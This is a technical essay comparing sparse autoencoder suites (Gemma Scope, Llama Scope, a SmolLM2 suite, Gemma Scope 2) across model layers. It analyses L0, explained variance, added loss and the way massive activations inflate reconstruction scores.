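Gemma Scope's released files are named by average L0, and Neuronpedia displays one 16,384-latent SAE per layer by default. In the 2B model, the displayed SAE has an L0 of 141 at layer 2 (*gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-res-16k*), 82 at layer 12 and 78 at layer 16 (*gemma-2-2b · 16-gemmascope-res-16k*). This decline doesn't establish that later layers need fewer active latents, because it depends on which sparsity level is displayed for each layer.

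These numbers only reflect which SAE someone picked for display. The download page, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, has six SAEs of this width for layer 2, with L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. At layer 19 the default has an L0 of 73, but Neuronpedia also has one of the same width with an L0 of 137 (*gemma-2-2b · 19-gemmascope-res-16k__l0-137*). L0 across layers 2, 12 and 19 can therefore fall (141, 82, 73) or rise (53, 82, 137), depending on which SAEs are picked from the release.

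The defaults appear to be the ones with L0 closest to 100. At layer 2, 141 is slightly closer to 100 than 53 is, and at layer 19, 73 is closer than 137.

A natural profile would show the L0 that one fixed $\lambda$ produces at every layer, but the file names don't give $\lambda$. Nor do the lists of L0 values settle the matter. For layer 6 at the larger width of 65,536, Google offers L0 values of 17, 30, 56, 107 and 208. These cover a somewhat narrower range than the layer-2 values, which could be due to depth, width or different penalties. (The recipe has since changed: *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a quadratic L0 penalty and an added penalty against latents that fire very often.)

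*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of what SAEs fail to reconstruct, compares layers better by setting a target L0 and using the SAE closest to it at each layer. It also drops the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

Even so, an SAE's L0 doesn't always closely match its target. At layer 2, the SAE for a target of 50 has an L0 of 53, but the one for a target of 100 has an L0 of 141.

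### Two matched layers of Gemma 2 9B

Two of the default SAEs for the 9B model have full evaluations and similar L0 values. They are Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, about a quarter of the way through the network, and *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, about three quarters of the way through. Both have 16,384 latents.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 105.3 | 117.6 |
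| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of input and reconstruction | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mean squared error | 1.09 | 8.94 |
| Average length of the input | 124 | 444 |
| Loss of the intact model | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Loss with the SAE spliced in | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Added loss | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Loss recovered | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Explained variance is about the same at layers 9 and 31, but the added loss is about four times as large at layer 31. The SAE at layer 9 raises perplexity by about 3%, and the one at layer 31 raises it by about 13%. Because the losses are reported to only two decimal places, the true ratio could be anywhere from about three to six. The KL divergence, which measures how far the SAE shifts the model's distribution over next tokens, rises from 0.03 to 0.11 and so supports a ratio of that size.

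The small mismatch in L0 can't explain the extra loss, because the layer-31 SAE has 12% more active latents, which should reduce its added loss. With equal L0, its added loss would probably be slightly higher and its explained variance slightly lower, so its one-point lead in explained variance isn't evidence of better reconstruction.

Mean squared error is 8.2 times as large at layer 31 as at the earlier layer, but the squared length of a typical activation is about 13 times as large, so the later SAE's error is smaller relative to squared length. Its higher cosine similarity is consistent with this. Explained variance shows no such advantage, perhaps because the average activation is a larger part of the total at layer 31. The average is a constant vector, which is easy to reproduce and raises cosine similarity, but explained variance leaves it out.

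Loss recovered is almost the same at the two layers, even though the added loss is 0.03 at one and 0.12 at the other. The ablated loss is 12.44 at both, 9.64 above the intact loss, so both scores are within about 1% of perfect.

Results from two layers aren't enough to tell what happens between them, and the default SAEs are poorly suited to filling that gap. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 20-gemmascope-res-16k* has an L0 of only 68, so a worse result there could come from sparsity alone. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 8-gemmascope-res-16k* has an L0 of 99, which would be a good match, but layer 8 is right next to layer 9.

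### Gemma 2 2B, layer by layer

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* fills in the missing layers for the smaller model. Besides the group averages, its appendix gives baseline figures for an SAE at each of the 26 residual layers of the unpruned model. The paper reports loss recovered but not L0, though most of the missing L0 values can be found by comparison with Neuronpedia.

At layer 12, the pruning study reports a mean squared error of 1.539, a cosine similarity of 0.922 and a loss recovered of 0.9885. Neuronpedia lists 1.54 and 0.92 for the first two, and its losses give a loss recovered of about 0.988. The two sources almost certainly evaluated the same SAE, so their explained variances (0.875 and 0.75) must differ because they calculated them differently. The study probably used the default SAE at the other layers too, in which case the default L0 values apply to its figures.

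Loss recovered can be turned back into added loss if the ablated loss is known. In Gemma 2 it should be the same at every layer. The blocks have no bias terms, so a stream of zeros stays zero up to the output, where every token gets the same probability. The three Neuronpedia evaluations, from two models and three depths, all have an ablated loss of 12.44. (The ablated losses for Gemma-7B did vary with depth, perhaps because that evaluation left the start-of-sequence token in place.) With an intact loss of 2.94, the conversion is

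$$\Delta=(1-\text{loss recovered})\times(12.44-2.94).$$

For layer 12 this gives 0.11, which matches Neuronpedia's own losses. The table shows the seven layers with a known default L0. The explained variance figures all come from the pruning study, and can be compared with each other but not with the 9B figures.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Default L0 | Explained variance | Mean squared error | Added loss |
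|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 0.914 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 68 | 0.871 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 82 | 0.875 | 1.54 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 84 | 0.871 | 2.17 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 78 | 0.879 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 73 | 0.883 | 5.53 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 71 | 0.875 | 7.25 | 0.17 |

Layers 5, 19 and 20 make the cleanest comparison because their SAEs have similar L0s. Neuronpedia's default L0 is 68 for layer 5 and 73 for layer 19, and the layer-20 SAE that Lieberum and colleagues name as the one in their online demo has an L0 of 71. Explained variance is almost the same at all three layers, but the added loss is twice as high at layers 19 and 20 as at layer 5. Mean squared error grows about fourteenfold from layer 5 to layer 20, nearly all because the activation vectors become longer. The 9B model shows the same pattern, but with less closely matched L0s.

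Layer 2 looks much better than layer 5, but it has twice as many active latents (L0). Differences in L0 probably distort comparisons between neighbouring layers too. Explained variance falls from 0.914 at layer 2 to 0.883 at layer 3, rises to 0.906 at layer 4 and falls again to 0.871 at layer 5. This zigzag is more likely to come from uneven L0 values than from the network itself, especially as Gemma Scope reports smooth variation when comparing whole curves.

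From layer 5 to layer 21, explained variance stays between 0.867 and 0.891 with no clear trend. Most of the slight fall in the group averages therefore comes from the first few layers, which start high at 0.945 in layer 0, and the last few, which drop to 0.844 at layer 24. In GPT-2 small, explained variance fell through most of the network. The two suites differ in model, SAE type, training length and treatment of special tokens, so we can't tell which of these differences made Gemma Scope's curve flatter.

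The added loss follows a different pattern, rising from 0.03 at layer 0 to 0.17 at layer 20 and 0.33 at layer 25, so more than half of the increase happens in the last five layers. Splicing in the layer 25 SAE raises perplexity by about 39%. The scores move in steps equivalent to about 0.016 of loss, so a one-step difference between neighbouring layers means little. The study's KL-based score has finer steps and gets worse or stays level at every layer from 6 onwards.

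Worse reconstruction accounts for only part of the late increase in added loss. Between layers 20 and 24, the unexplained share of the variance grows by a quarter, from 0.125 to 0.156, while the added loss grows by about 80%. At layer 25, explained variance recovers to 0.863, but the added loss still rises. A higher L0 could explain the recovery, but it would make the rise in loss harder to explain, since extra latents should have reduced it. Near the output of GPT-2 small, reconstruction also improved while the damage to predictions grew.

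For the 9B model, the pruning study gives only averages across layers. Its average loss recovered is 0.990, which corresponds to an added loss of about 0.10, assuming the intact model's loss is the one listed on Neuronpedia. Layer 9 is well below that average and layer 31 is slightly above it.

### Later SAEs on other tests

SAEBench also tests whether SAE latents are useful for finding and removing concepts. In the 9B model, the SAEs at the later of the two matched layers add more loss but find concepts about as well as those at the earlier layer. With the single best latent for each concept, a simple classifier reaches an average accuracy of 0.81 at layer 9 and 0.80 at layer 31.

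The later SAE is usually better for removing concepts. In one test, researchers train a classifier on data where, for instance, gender predicts profession, then switch off the latents linked to the unwanted cue and measure how much of the bias disappears. With ten latents switched off, the score is 0.22 at layer 9 and 0.40 at layer 31, where 1 would mean complete removal. The pruning study finds the same trend in the 2B model, with averages of 0.17 for the early layers, 0.30 for the middle and 0.39 for the late ones.

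Earlier layers also do better on two other tests. When researchers try to make the model forget dangerous biology knowledge by clamping latents, the score is 0.29 at layer 9 and zero at layer 31. Karvonen and colleagues found scores near zero at the last layer they tested in both models, regardless of width. By that depth the model may already have retrieved the knowledge it needs for its answer.

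Feature absorption is also worse in the late layers of the 2B model. It occurs when a latent for a general feature, such as words starting with S, fails to activate on certain words because more specific latents activate instead. The average rate is about 0.07 in the early and middle layers and 0.12 in the late ones.

These scores depend on the model as well as the SAE. A concept that the model represents more clearly at layer 31 is easier to remove there, even if the SAE is no better.

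### Errors in the stream and errors in one block

All the evidence so far concerns the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues also compared residual SAEs with MLP and attention SAEs in the middle of each network, at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. The fraction of variance unexplained was roughly comparable at all three sites, but residual SAEs consistently increased the model's loss more than the other two.

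They base this conjecture on the stream being the bottleneck between layers. A small error there can do a lot of damage, whereas a large error in one block's output changes the stream very little. Suppose an MLP output has a twentieth of the stream's variance, and the SAEs at both sites leave 20% of the variance at their own site unexplained. The MLP SAE then adds an error equal to 1% of the stream's variance, and the residual SAE adds one equal to 20%.

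Lieberum and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but ablation results support it. They point out that replacing the whole residual stream with its average raises the loss far more than replacing a single layer's output with its average. Zeroing a single MLP output in Gemma-7B barely raises the loss, which fits the same pattern.

The attention SAEs reconstruct the outputs of the heads before a linear map turns them into a contribution to the residual stream. That map can shrink some errors and enlarge others, so unexplained variance at this site is an even less direct guide to how much the reconstruction changes the stream.

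## Llama Scope: fifty active latents at every layer

Researchers at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes released Llama Scope in October 2024. They trained every SAE to use 50 latents per token, so comparing layers doesn't require searching for SAEs with similar L0 values, as it does in Gemma Scope. At equal L0 and width, SAEs on later layers score slightly better on explained variance than those on earlier layers, but they add several times as much to the model's loss. The paper's formula for explained variance may also inflate the later layers' scores.

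*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in its residual vector. Each layer has SAEs of two widths at each of four sites. At three of the sites, the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream after the MLP, the attention output and the MLP output. The fourth site has transcoders, which read the normalised residual stream entering the MLP and predict the MLP's output. Strictly speaking, the suite consists of 192 autoencoders and 64 transcoders. The narrow ones have 32,768 latents (eight for every entry of the residual vector) and the wide ones have 131,072.

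Layer numbers start at 0 and refer to the residual stream after each block, as in Gemma Scope. So Neuronpedia lists the layer-31 SAE at the output of the last block, a position that Bloom's GPT-2 suite left out.

Llama Scope trained its SAEs on passages of up to 1,024 tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books and code. A replication script in the group's code repository, *Language Model SAEs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), sets 800 million training tokens for the narrow SAEs and 1.6 billion for the wide ones, a fifth of what Gemma Scope used. Some of the wide SAEs' advantage may therefore come from longer training. Comparisons between layers are safer because every layer gets the same amount of text, although some layers may need more than others, as Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

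### From a fixed count to a threshold

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so they avoid the problem of longer activations weakening that penalty. Llama Scope still rescales the activations at each site to an average length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so that the same learning rate and other settings suit every layer.

They also changed how the SAE picks its 50 latents. Latent $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Gao and colleagues kept every direction at length 1 and ranked the latents by activation alone. He and colleagues let the lengths vary and rank the latents by $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, the length of the contribution. After training, they move that length into the activation, so that every direction has length 1 again, and replace the ranking with a single threshold $\theta$ for the whole SAE. They choose $\theta$ so that the average number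 of active latents on the training text is still 50:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\{\,i : f_i(x)>\theta\,\}\big| = 50 .$$

This turns the released SAEs into JumpReLU SAEs. Neuronpedia's *16-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* lists the narrow one at layer 16 as this type. A latent no longer becomes inactive just because others activate more strongly. He and colleagues compared the narrow residual SAEs before and after the conversion and found nearly identical results. In their plot, explained variance changes by no more than about 0.025 at any layer, which is small, but some of the differences between layers are no larger.

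With a threshold, L0 can drift from 50 when the activations change. Llama Scope tested its layer-15 SAEs on passages of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. L0 rose to 55, and squared error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Bloom's SAEs performed far worse on long passages, probably because GPT-2, unlike Llama, has learned position vectors. The Llama Scope test covered only one middle layer, so it doesn't show how SAEs at early layers perform on long passages.

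The group has since started a successor, Llama Scope 2. *Llamascopium*, the documentation for OpenMOSS's current software library, uses as its example a transcoder for the small model Qwen3-1.7B with 128 active latents instead of 50.

### Layers 7, 15 and 23

Llama Scope plots the residual SAEs at layers 7, 15 and 23, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Each plot shows a TopK SAE and an L1 baseline at each of two widths. The ranges below are read off the plots' axes, so either end could be off by about one gridline.

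| Layer | Explained variance, all four SAEs | Added loss, all four SAEs | Explained variance, wide TopK | Added loss, wide TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | about 0.71 | about 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.16–0.28 | about 0.73 | 0.162 |
| 23 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.30–0.54 | about 0.76 | about 0.30 |

The last two columns separate the best TopK SAE from the rest. Llama Scope reports that TopK SAEs do better than L1 SAEs of the same width, and that wide SAEs do better than narrow ones of the same type. The wide TopK SAE must therefore be at the favourable end of each range and the narrow L1 SAE at the other. The table's only exact figure, an added loss of 0.162 for the wide TopK SAE at layer 15, supports this because it is at the bottom of the plotted range.

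The L1 baselines are less useful for comparing layers. They use around 150 active latents, but the exact number varies with depth, as it does in Bloom's table. Including them also makes the range at each layer wider than it is for the TopK SAEs alone.

For the wide TopK SAEs, explained variance improves slightly from layer 7 to layer 23, but the loss added by splicing in the SAE more than triples. Perplexity rises by about 9% at layer 7, 18% at layer 15 and 35% at layer 23. Dividing the added loss by the unexplained share of the variance gives about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.25 at those layers. By that measure, the same proportional error adds about four times as much loss at layer 23 as at layer 7.

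The jump in added loss at layer 23 is too large to come from misreading the plots. Even the worst of the four SAEs at layer 15, with about three times as many active latents, adds no more loss than the best one at layer 23, to within about one gridline. The ranges of added loss at layers 7 and 15 overlap, but the lowest and highest values are both higher at layer 15.

### The other layers

*Llama Scope* also plots all 32 layers, and some have more extreme values than the three above. For the narrow residual SAEs, including the L1 baselines, the explained-variance axis runs from about 0.6 to 0.9 and the added-loss axis from about 0.05 to 2. For the wide SAEs, the added-loss axis runs from about 0.02 to 1. The added-loss axes are logarithmic, so the added loss varies by well over a factor of ten across the network, compared with a factor of about three between layers 7 and 23.

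Values near 0.9 for explained variance and near 1 for added loss must therefore come from other layers. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the first layer had the highest explained variance and the last layer had the highest added loss. Llama probably follows the same pattern. If so, explained variance falls near the start by much more than it rises from layer 7 to layer 23. An added loss of 1 would multiply perplexity by 2.7, so the SAE makes the model's predictions much worse at the worst layers.

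### What the average activation does to explained variance

He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$\text{EV}_{\text{raw}} = 1-\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

This metric divides by the raw squared length of the activation rather than its variance around the mean, so an SAE can score well just by reproducing the average activation $\mu$ with its decoder bias.

Let $V$ be the variance around the mean, and let $r=\|\mu\|_2^2/V$. If we divide the average error by the average squared length, which is $V+\|\mu\|_2^2=V(1+r)$, the two versions are related by

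$$\text{EV}_{\text{raw}} = 1-\frac{1-\text{EV}}{1+r}.$$

When $\mu$ is zero, the versions are equal. Otherwise the raw version is higher for any imperfect SAE, and the gap grows with $r$. Three hypothetical layers show how this can change the trend across depth.

| | Variance around the mean | Squared length of the mean | Squared error | Centred EV | Raw EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
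| Middle layer | 100 | 25 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Late layer | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The SAEs at the early and middle layers reconstruct the variation equally well, but the mean activation adds six points to the middle one's raw explained variance (EV). The late-layer SAE is clearly worse, yet it has the highest raw EV of the three. An SAE that always output the mean would have a centred EV of zero at all three layers, but a raw EV of 0.50 at the late layer.

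A modest mean vector could produce the whole rise in explained variance (EV) between layers 7 and 23. Suppose the centred EV were 0.71 at both layers and the mean were zero at layer 7. The raw EV would still rise from 0.71 to 0.76 if the mean made up about 17% of the average squared length at layer 23. If the mean made up half of it, a centred EV of only 0.52 at layer 23 would give the same raw score. The slight improvement with depth is therefore weak evidence that later layers are easier to reconstruct.

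In the other suites, the mean made little difference at the two GPT-2 small layers that Bloom rechecked, but it may be larger at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B than at layer 9. Finding out how much it matters for Llama would require measuring $\mu$ at each layer and recalculating the scores.

The formula also applies to one activation at a time, and researchers can average it over tokens in two ways. Take two tokens with squared lengths of 10 and 1,000 and squared errors of 5 and 200. Averaging their separate scores gives 0.65. Calculating one score from the total error and total squared length gives 0.80, because the longer vector counts for more. If vector lengths vary more at some layers than at others, the choice of method could change how the score varies with depth.

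Neither issue affects the added loss, and a large mean could not plausibly explain its rise. The added loss more than triples between layer 7 and layer 23. If it were proportional to the unexplained share of the variance, that share would have to rise from 0.29 to about 0.97 for poorer reconstruction alone to explain the increase. The layer 23 SAE, with 131,072 latents, would then be capturing almost none of the variation.

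### The last layer of the instruction-tuned model

Llama Scope also tests the residual TopK SAEs of both widths, at every layer, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made by training the base model further to follow instructions. The test used about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The SAEs transferred without a significant increase in added loss or L0, except at layer 31, where they did much worse at both widths.

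The plot's L0 axis runs up to about 1,000. The SAEs at the other layers stay near 50, so the higher values presumably come from layer 31, where hundreds of latents must be firing on a typical token. This is possible because the SAEs use a threshold. If they had kept their TopK encoders, L0 would have stayed at 50, and the mismatch would have appeared only in the reconstruction.

Llama Scope mentions the exception in a footnote and leaves its cause open. One possible cause is that the vectors at layer 31 are longer in the tuned model. These vectors go only to the final normalisation, which removes their length before the model computes its predictions, so further training could lengthen them without affecting the output. The encoder values would grow with them, and many more latents would pass a threshold set on the base model. Length matters in earlier layers because later blocks add their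 outputs to the same vector. Comparing the average vector lengths at layer 31 in the two models would be a simple test.

At layer 15, the wide SAE adds 0.090 to the tuned model's loss and 0.162 to the base model's. *Llama Scope* cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the SAE suits the tuned model better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

### Guidelines for silent and dense latents

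He et al. used two rules of thumb to check training. They considered it satisfactory if about 10% of latents never activated over 100,000 tokens, and accepted a higher share in wider SAEs. They also aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to activate on more than 10% of tokens. Both rules are the same for every layer, so they don't show how the number of inactive or overly active latents changes with depth.

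The 10% should not be read as a rate of dead latents. The window is a hundred times shorter than the one Gao and colleagues used, and He and colleagues themselves count extremely rare latents among the silent ones. They found dead latents to be such a minor problem that they left out the extra loss term that other trainers use to revive them. (The repository's news page later named low-rank attention outputs as the main cause of dead latents at that site.)

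The limit on dense latents turns out to be redundant for TopK SAEs with 50 active latents. Firing frequencies add up to L0, so fewer than 500 latents can each fire on more than a tenth of tokens:

$$N_{\text{dense}} < \frac{50}{0.1}=500 .$$

That is about 1.5% of a narrow SAE and 0.4% of a wide one, so both meet the 2% limit automatically. The L1 baselines, with an L0 of around 150, could exceed it.

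The fixed L0 makes the firing-frequency histograms easier to compare between layers than those of Bloom's suite. The average latent in a narrow SAE fires on about one token in 655 at every layer, so a difference between two layers' histograms reflects how the firing is spread over the dictionary. He et al. show these histograms for layers 7, 15 and 23. They expected the shift to lower frequencies in the wide SAEs, because the same 50 activations per token are spread over four times as many latents.

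### Which site does best

*Llama Scope* reports that residual SAEs generally do better than those at other sites on L0, explained variance and added loss. For Gemma 2, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that the unexplained share of variance was roughly comparable across sites and that residual SAEs added the most loss. The axes of the plots in *Llama Scope* also indicate that residual SAEs added the most loss, which contradicts the paper's own claim about added loss.

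| Site, narrow SAEs | Explained variance over all layers | Added loss over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.6–0.9 | 0.05–2 |
| Attention output | 0.6–0.9 | 0.001–0.01 |
| MLP output | 0.5–0.9 | 0.02–0.2 |
| Transcoder | 0.4–0.9 | 0.02–0.3 |

These ranges are approximate and include the L1 baselines, but that doesn't change the comparison of added loss, because even the best residual SAE adds several times as much as the worst attention SAE. Among the TopK models, the residual SAEs can't have a better L0 than the others, because all of them have an L0 of 50. The claim could hold for explained variance, where the residual range starts higher than the MLP and transcoder ranges.

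Differences in definitions don't resolve the contradiction. Both papers measure added loss in the same way, and both read the residual stream after the MLP. For the attention site, Llama Scope uses the output of the attention layer, whereas Gemma Scope uses the output of the heads before the linear map into the residual stream. A table in the Llama Scope paper gives both the same label. This difference could change the scores of the attention SAEs, but it doesn't affect the comparison between residual and MLP SAEs, where the Llama Scope plots also contradict the text.

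Llama Scope suggests that residual SAEs do better because some features are spread over the outputs of several layers. One block's output would then contain only a small part of such a feature, which could act as noise during training. This might account for the lower explained variance of SAEs trained on individual blocks, but it gives no reason for residual SAEs to add less loss, and in the plots they add more. Explained variance is also hard to compare between sites, because the raw EV formula gives a higher score to a site with a larger average activation for the same quality of reconstruction.

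## Suites that fix sparsity by design: SmolLM2, Gemma Scope 2 and a shared dictionary

Several suites released after Llama Scope also keep L0 within a narrow range across layers, but their depth profiles still differ. Explained variance peaks in the middle of SmolLM2-135M but falls steadily through Gemma 3 1B. A few extremely large activations probably cause at least part of this difference, because they can raise a layer's explained variance even if the SAE reconstructs everything else no better.

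### Thirty layers of SmolLM2

SmolLM2-135M is a small open-weight model from Hugging Face, with 30 layers and 576 entries in its residual vector. In 2026, Hugging Face user juiceb0xc0de released one SAE per layer as the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*. Each SAE has 18,432 latents, of which at most 50 should be active on a token. Every layer uses the same settings, including the random seed.

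| Layer | EV | L0 | Training steps | Layer | EV | L0 | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 45.8 | 4,751 | 15 | 0.983 | 46.3 | 2,001 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 45.2 | 5,000 | 16 | 0.980 | 48.3 | 2,251 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 44.4 | 4,501 | 17 | 0.976 | 45.9 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 48.5 | 4,001 | 18 | 0.974 | 45.1 | 2,001 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 49.4 | 4,001 | 19 | 0.971 | 46.3 | 2,251 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 50.1 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.967 | 46.2 | 2,251 |
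| 6 | 0.930 | 45.7 | 3,751 | 21 | 0.960 | 45.9 | 2,501 |
| 7 | 0.934 | 45.4 | 3,751 | 22 | 0.951 | 46.1 | 2,501 |
| 8 | 0.943 | 45.6 | 4,251 | 23 | 0.932 | 46.3 | 2,751 |
| 9 | 0.939 | 45.6 | 3,751 | 24 | 0.936 | 46.0 | 3,001 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 43.1 | 4,751 | 25 | 0.928 | 47.5 | 3,501 |
| 11 | 0.989 | 48.0 | 2,251 | 26 | 0.911 | 46.5 | 3,501 |
| 12 | 0.986 | 47.9 | 2,001 | 27 | 0.911 | 46.9 | 3,001 |
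| 13 | 0.985 | 47.5 | 2,001 | 28 | 0.889 | 46.8 | 3,251 |
| 14 | 0.984 | 45.6 | 2,001 | 29 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 3,251 |

None of the 30 SAEs has dead latents, though an auxiliary loss that revives inactive ones was active throughout training. L0 stays between about 43 and 50. The value at layer 5 is 50.1, slightly more than a strict limit of 50 would allow, so the L0 figures are probably not exact. These small differences in L0 don't explain how unexplained variance changes across layers, since layer 4 has more active latents than layer 11 but leaves almost six times as much variance unexplained.

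Explained variance stays between 0.93 and 0.96 for the first eleven layers, jumps to 0.989 at layer 11, and then falls at almost every layer, to 0.873 at the last. The jump is strange because the unexplained share drops from 6.0% to 1.1% across a single block, when the residual stream already contains the output of eleven earlier blocks. It does not coincide with the trainer's switch to faster hardware, which happened between layers 4 and 5.

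The SAEs also trained for different lengths of time, because each run stopped once its explained variance levelled off. The SAEs at layers 11 to 20 had the highest scores but the least training, stopping after 2,001 to 2,251 steps, or about 66 to 74 million tokens. Those at layers 0 to 10 ran for 3,751 to 5,000 steps. At layers 27 to 29, however, the runs stopped while explained variance was still climbing, and the release notes recommend treating these low scores as lower bounds. The release doesn't report added loss, so it doesn't show whether splicing in an SAE also does the least harm at the middle layers.

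### Massive activations

A few very large numbers in the residual stream could produce a jump like the one at layer 11. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of an activation vector massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The squares of the two largest entries add up to about 9.3 million, whereas a vector whose 4,096 entries were all at the median would have a squared length of 164.

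In LLaMA2-7B, these massive values appear in two fixed entries of the vector, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only at the first token. Their size hardly depends on the text, and LLaMA2-7B seems to use them as constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages in that model, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero destroyed the model's predictions.

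Massive activations also follow a typical pattern across layers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up over many layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the rise and fall in Llama and Qwen models to individual blocks. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream. The middle blocks change them very little, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP of the seventh layer produces the values, and the MLPs of the last two layers remove them.

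A passage of 100 tokens shows how much one such vector can do to explained variance. Suppose 99 of the tokens have ordinary activations with a mean of zero and a squared length of 100 each, and the SAE leaves a squared error of 20 on every one. Over those 99 tokens, FVU is 0.20. The remaining token has a vector about 32 times as long, with a squared length of 100,000, and the SAE reconstructs it with the same error of 20. Over all 100 tokens,

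$$\text{FVU} = \frac{100\times 20}{99\times 100 + 100{,}000 - 1{,}000} \approx 0.018 .$$

(The 1,000 is subtracted because the long vector also shifts the mean.) Explained variance rises from 0.80 to 0.98, although the SAE reconstructs the other 99 tokens no better than before.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this happens in real models. They split the error along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. If that direction carries a share $w$ of the variance, then

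$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

The approximation works because their SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction carries 99.9% of the variance. An SAE there explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

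The dominant direction's share of the variance also changes with depth. Delisle and Tan measured it at every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column below applies their formula to a hypothetical suite of SAEs that reconstruct the dominant direction perfectly and leave 15% of the remaining variance unexplained at every layer.

| Layer of Pythia-160M | Variance along the dominant direction | EV of an equally good SAE |
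|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 87% | 0.98 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.92 |
| 11 | 64% | 0.95 |

The imaginary SAEs are equally good outside the dominant direction, but their scores rise to a plateau of 0.99 and fall again near the end. In untrained copies of the model, the dominant direction carries only about 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer, so the model acquires this structure during training.

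The length of the test passages can also change the score, because the first token has more weight in a short passage. Delisle and Tan found that one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M had an explained variance of 0.976 on 128-token passages and 0.881 on 2,049-token passages. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction changed little, from 0.194 on the short passages to 0.178 on the long ones.

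Excluding the first token greatly reduces the dominant direction's share in only some models. The share falls from 97% to 4% in the middle of GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it falls only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M, where other tokens also have massive activations, and it stays above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations may explain the SmolLM2 results, but this is an inference. The release notes don't mention them or specify whether the first token counted towards explained variance. If layer 10 has no dominant direction and the SAEs at both layers leave 6% of the ordinary variance unexplained, a new direction carrying about 82% of the variance at layer 11 would produce the whole jump. The short training runs would also fit this explanation, since an SAE that quickly learns one dominant direction has little explained variance left to gain. The slow decline after layer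 11 would fit too, if the ordinary activations kept growing while the massive ones stayed the same size.

The main reason for doubt is that the jump comes about 40% of the way through SmolLM2, whereas the massive activations traced in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* appear within roughly the first fifth of the network. Measuring the variance along the leading direction at layers 10 and 11 would settle the question and need only a few thousand tokens and no new SAEs. Until someone does that, the peak at layer 11 is poor evidence that middle layers are easier to reconstruct.

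Added loss is a useful check because a long vector can't inflate it in the same way. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at layers 3, 12 and 23 of Pythia-1.4B. The loss with the SAE spliced in was 3.25, 3.23 and 3.67, respectively. At the same L0, the SAE at layer 23, the last layer, therefore adds about 0.4 more to the loss than the other two. The dominant direction carries only 11% of the variance at layer 23, compared with about 93% at layers 3 and 12.

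### Gemma Scope 2 sets a target

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released it in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page. The first Gemma Scope set a penalty and accepted the L0 that came out. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead choose a target $L^\star$ and penalise the squared distance from it:

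$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|f(x)\|_0-L^\star\big)^2 .$$

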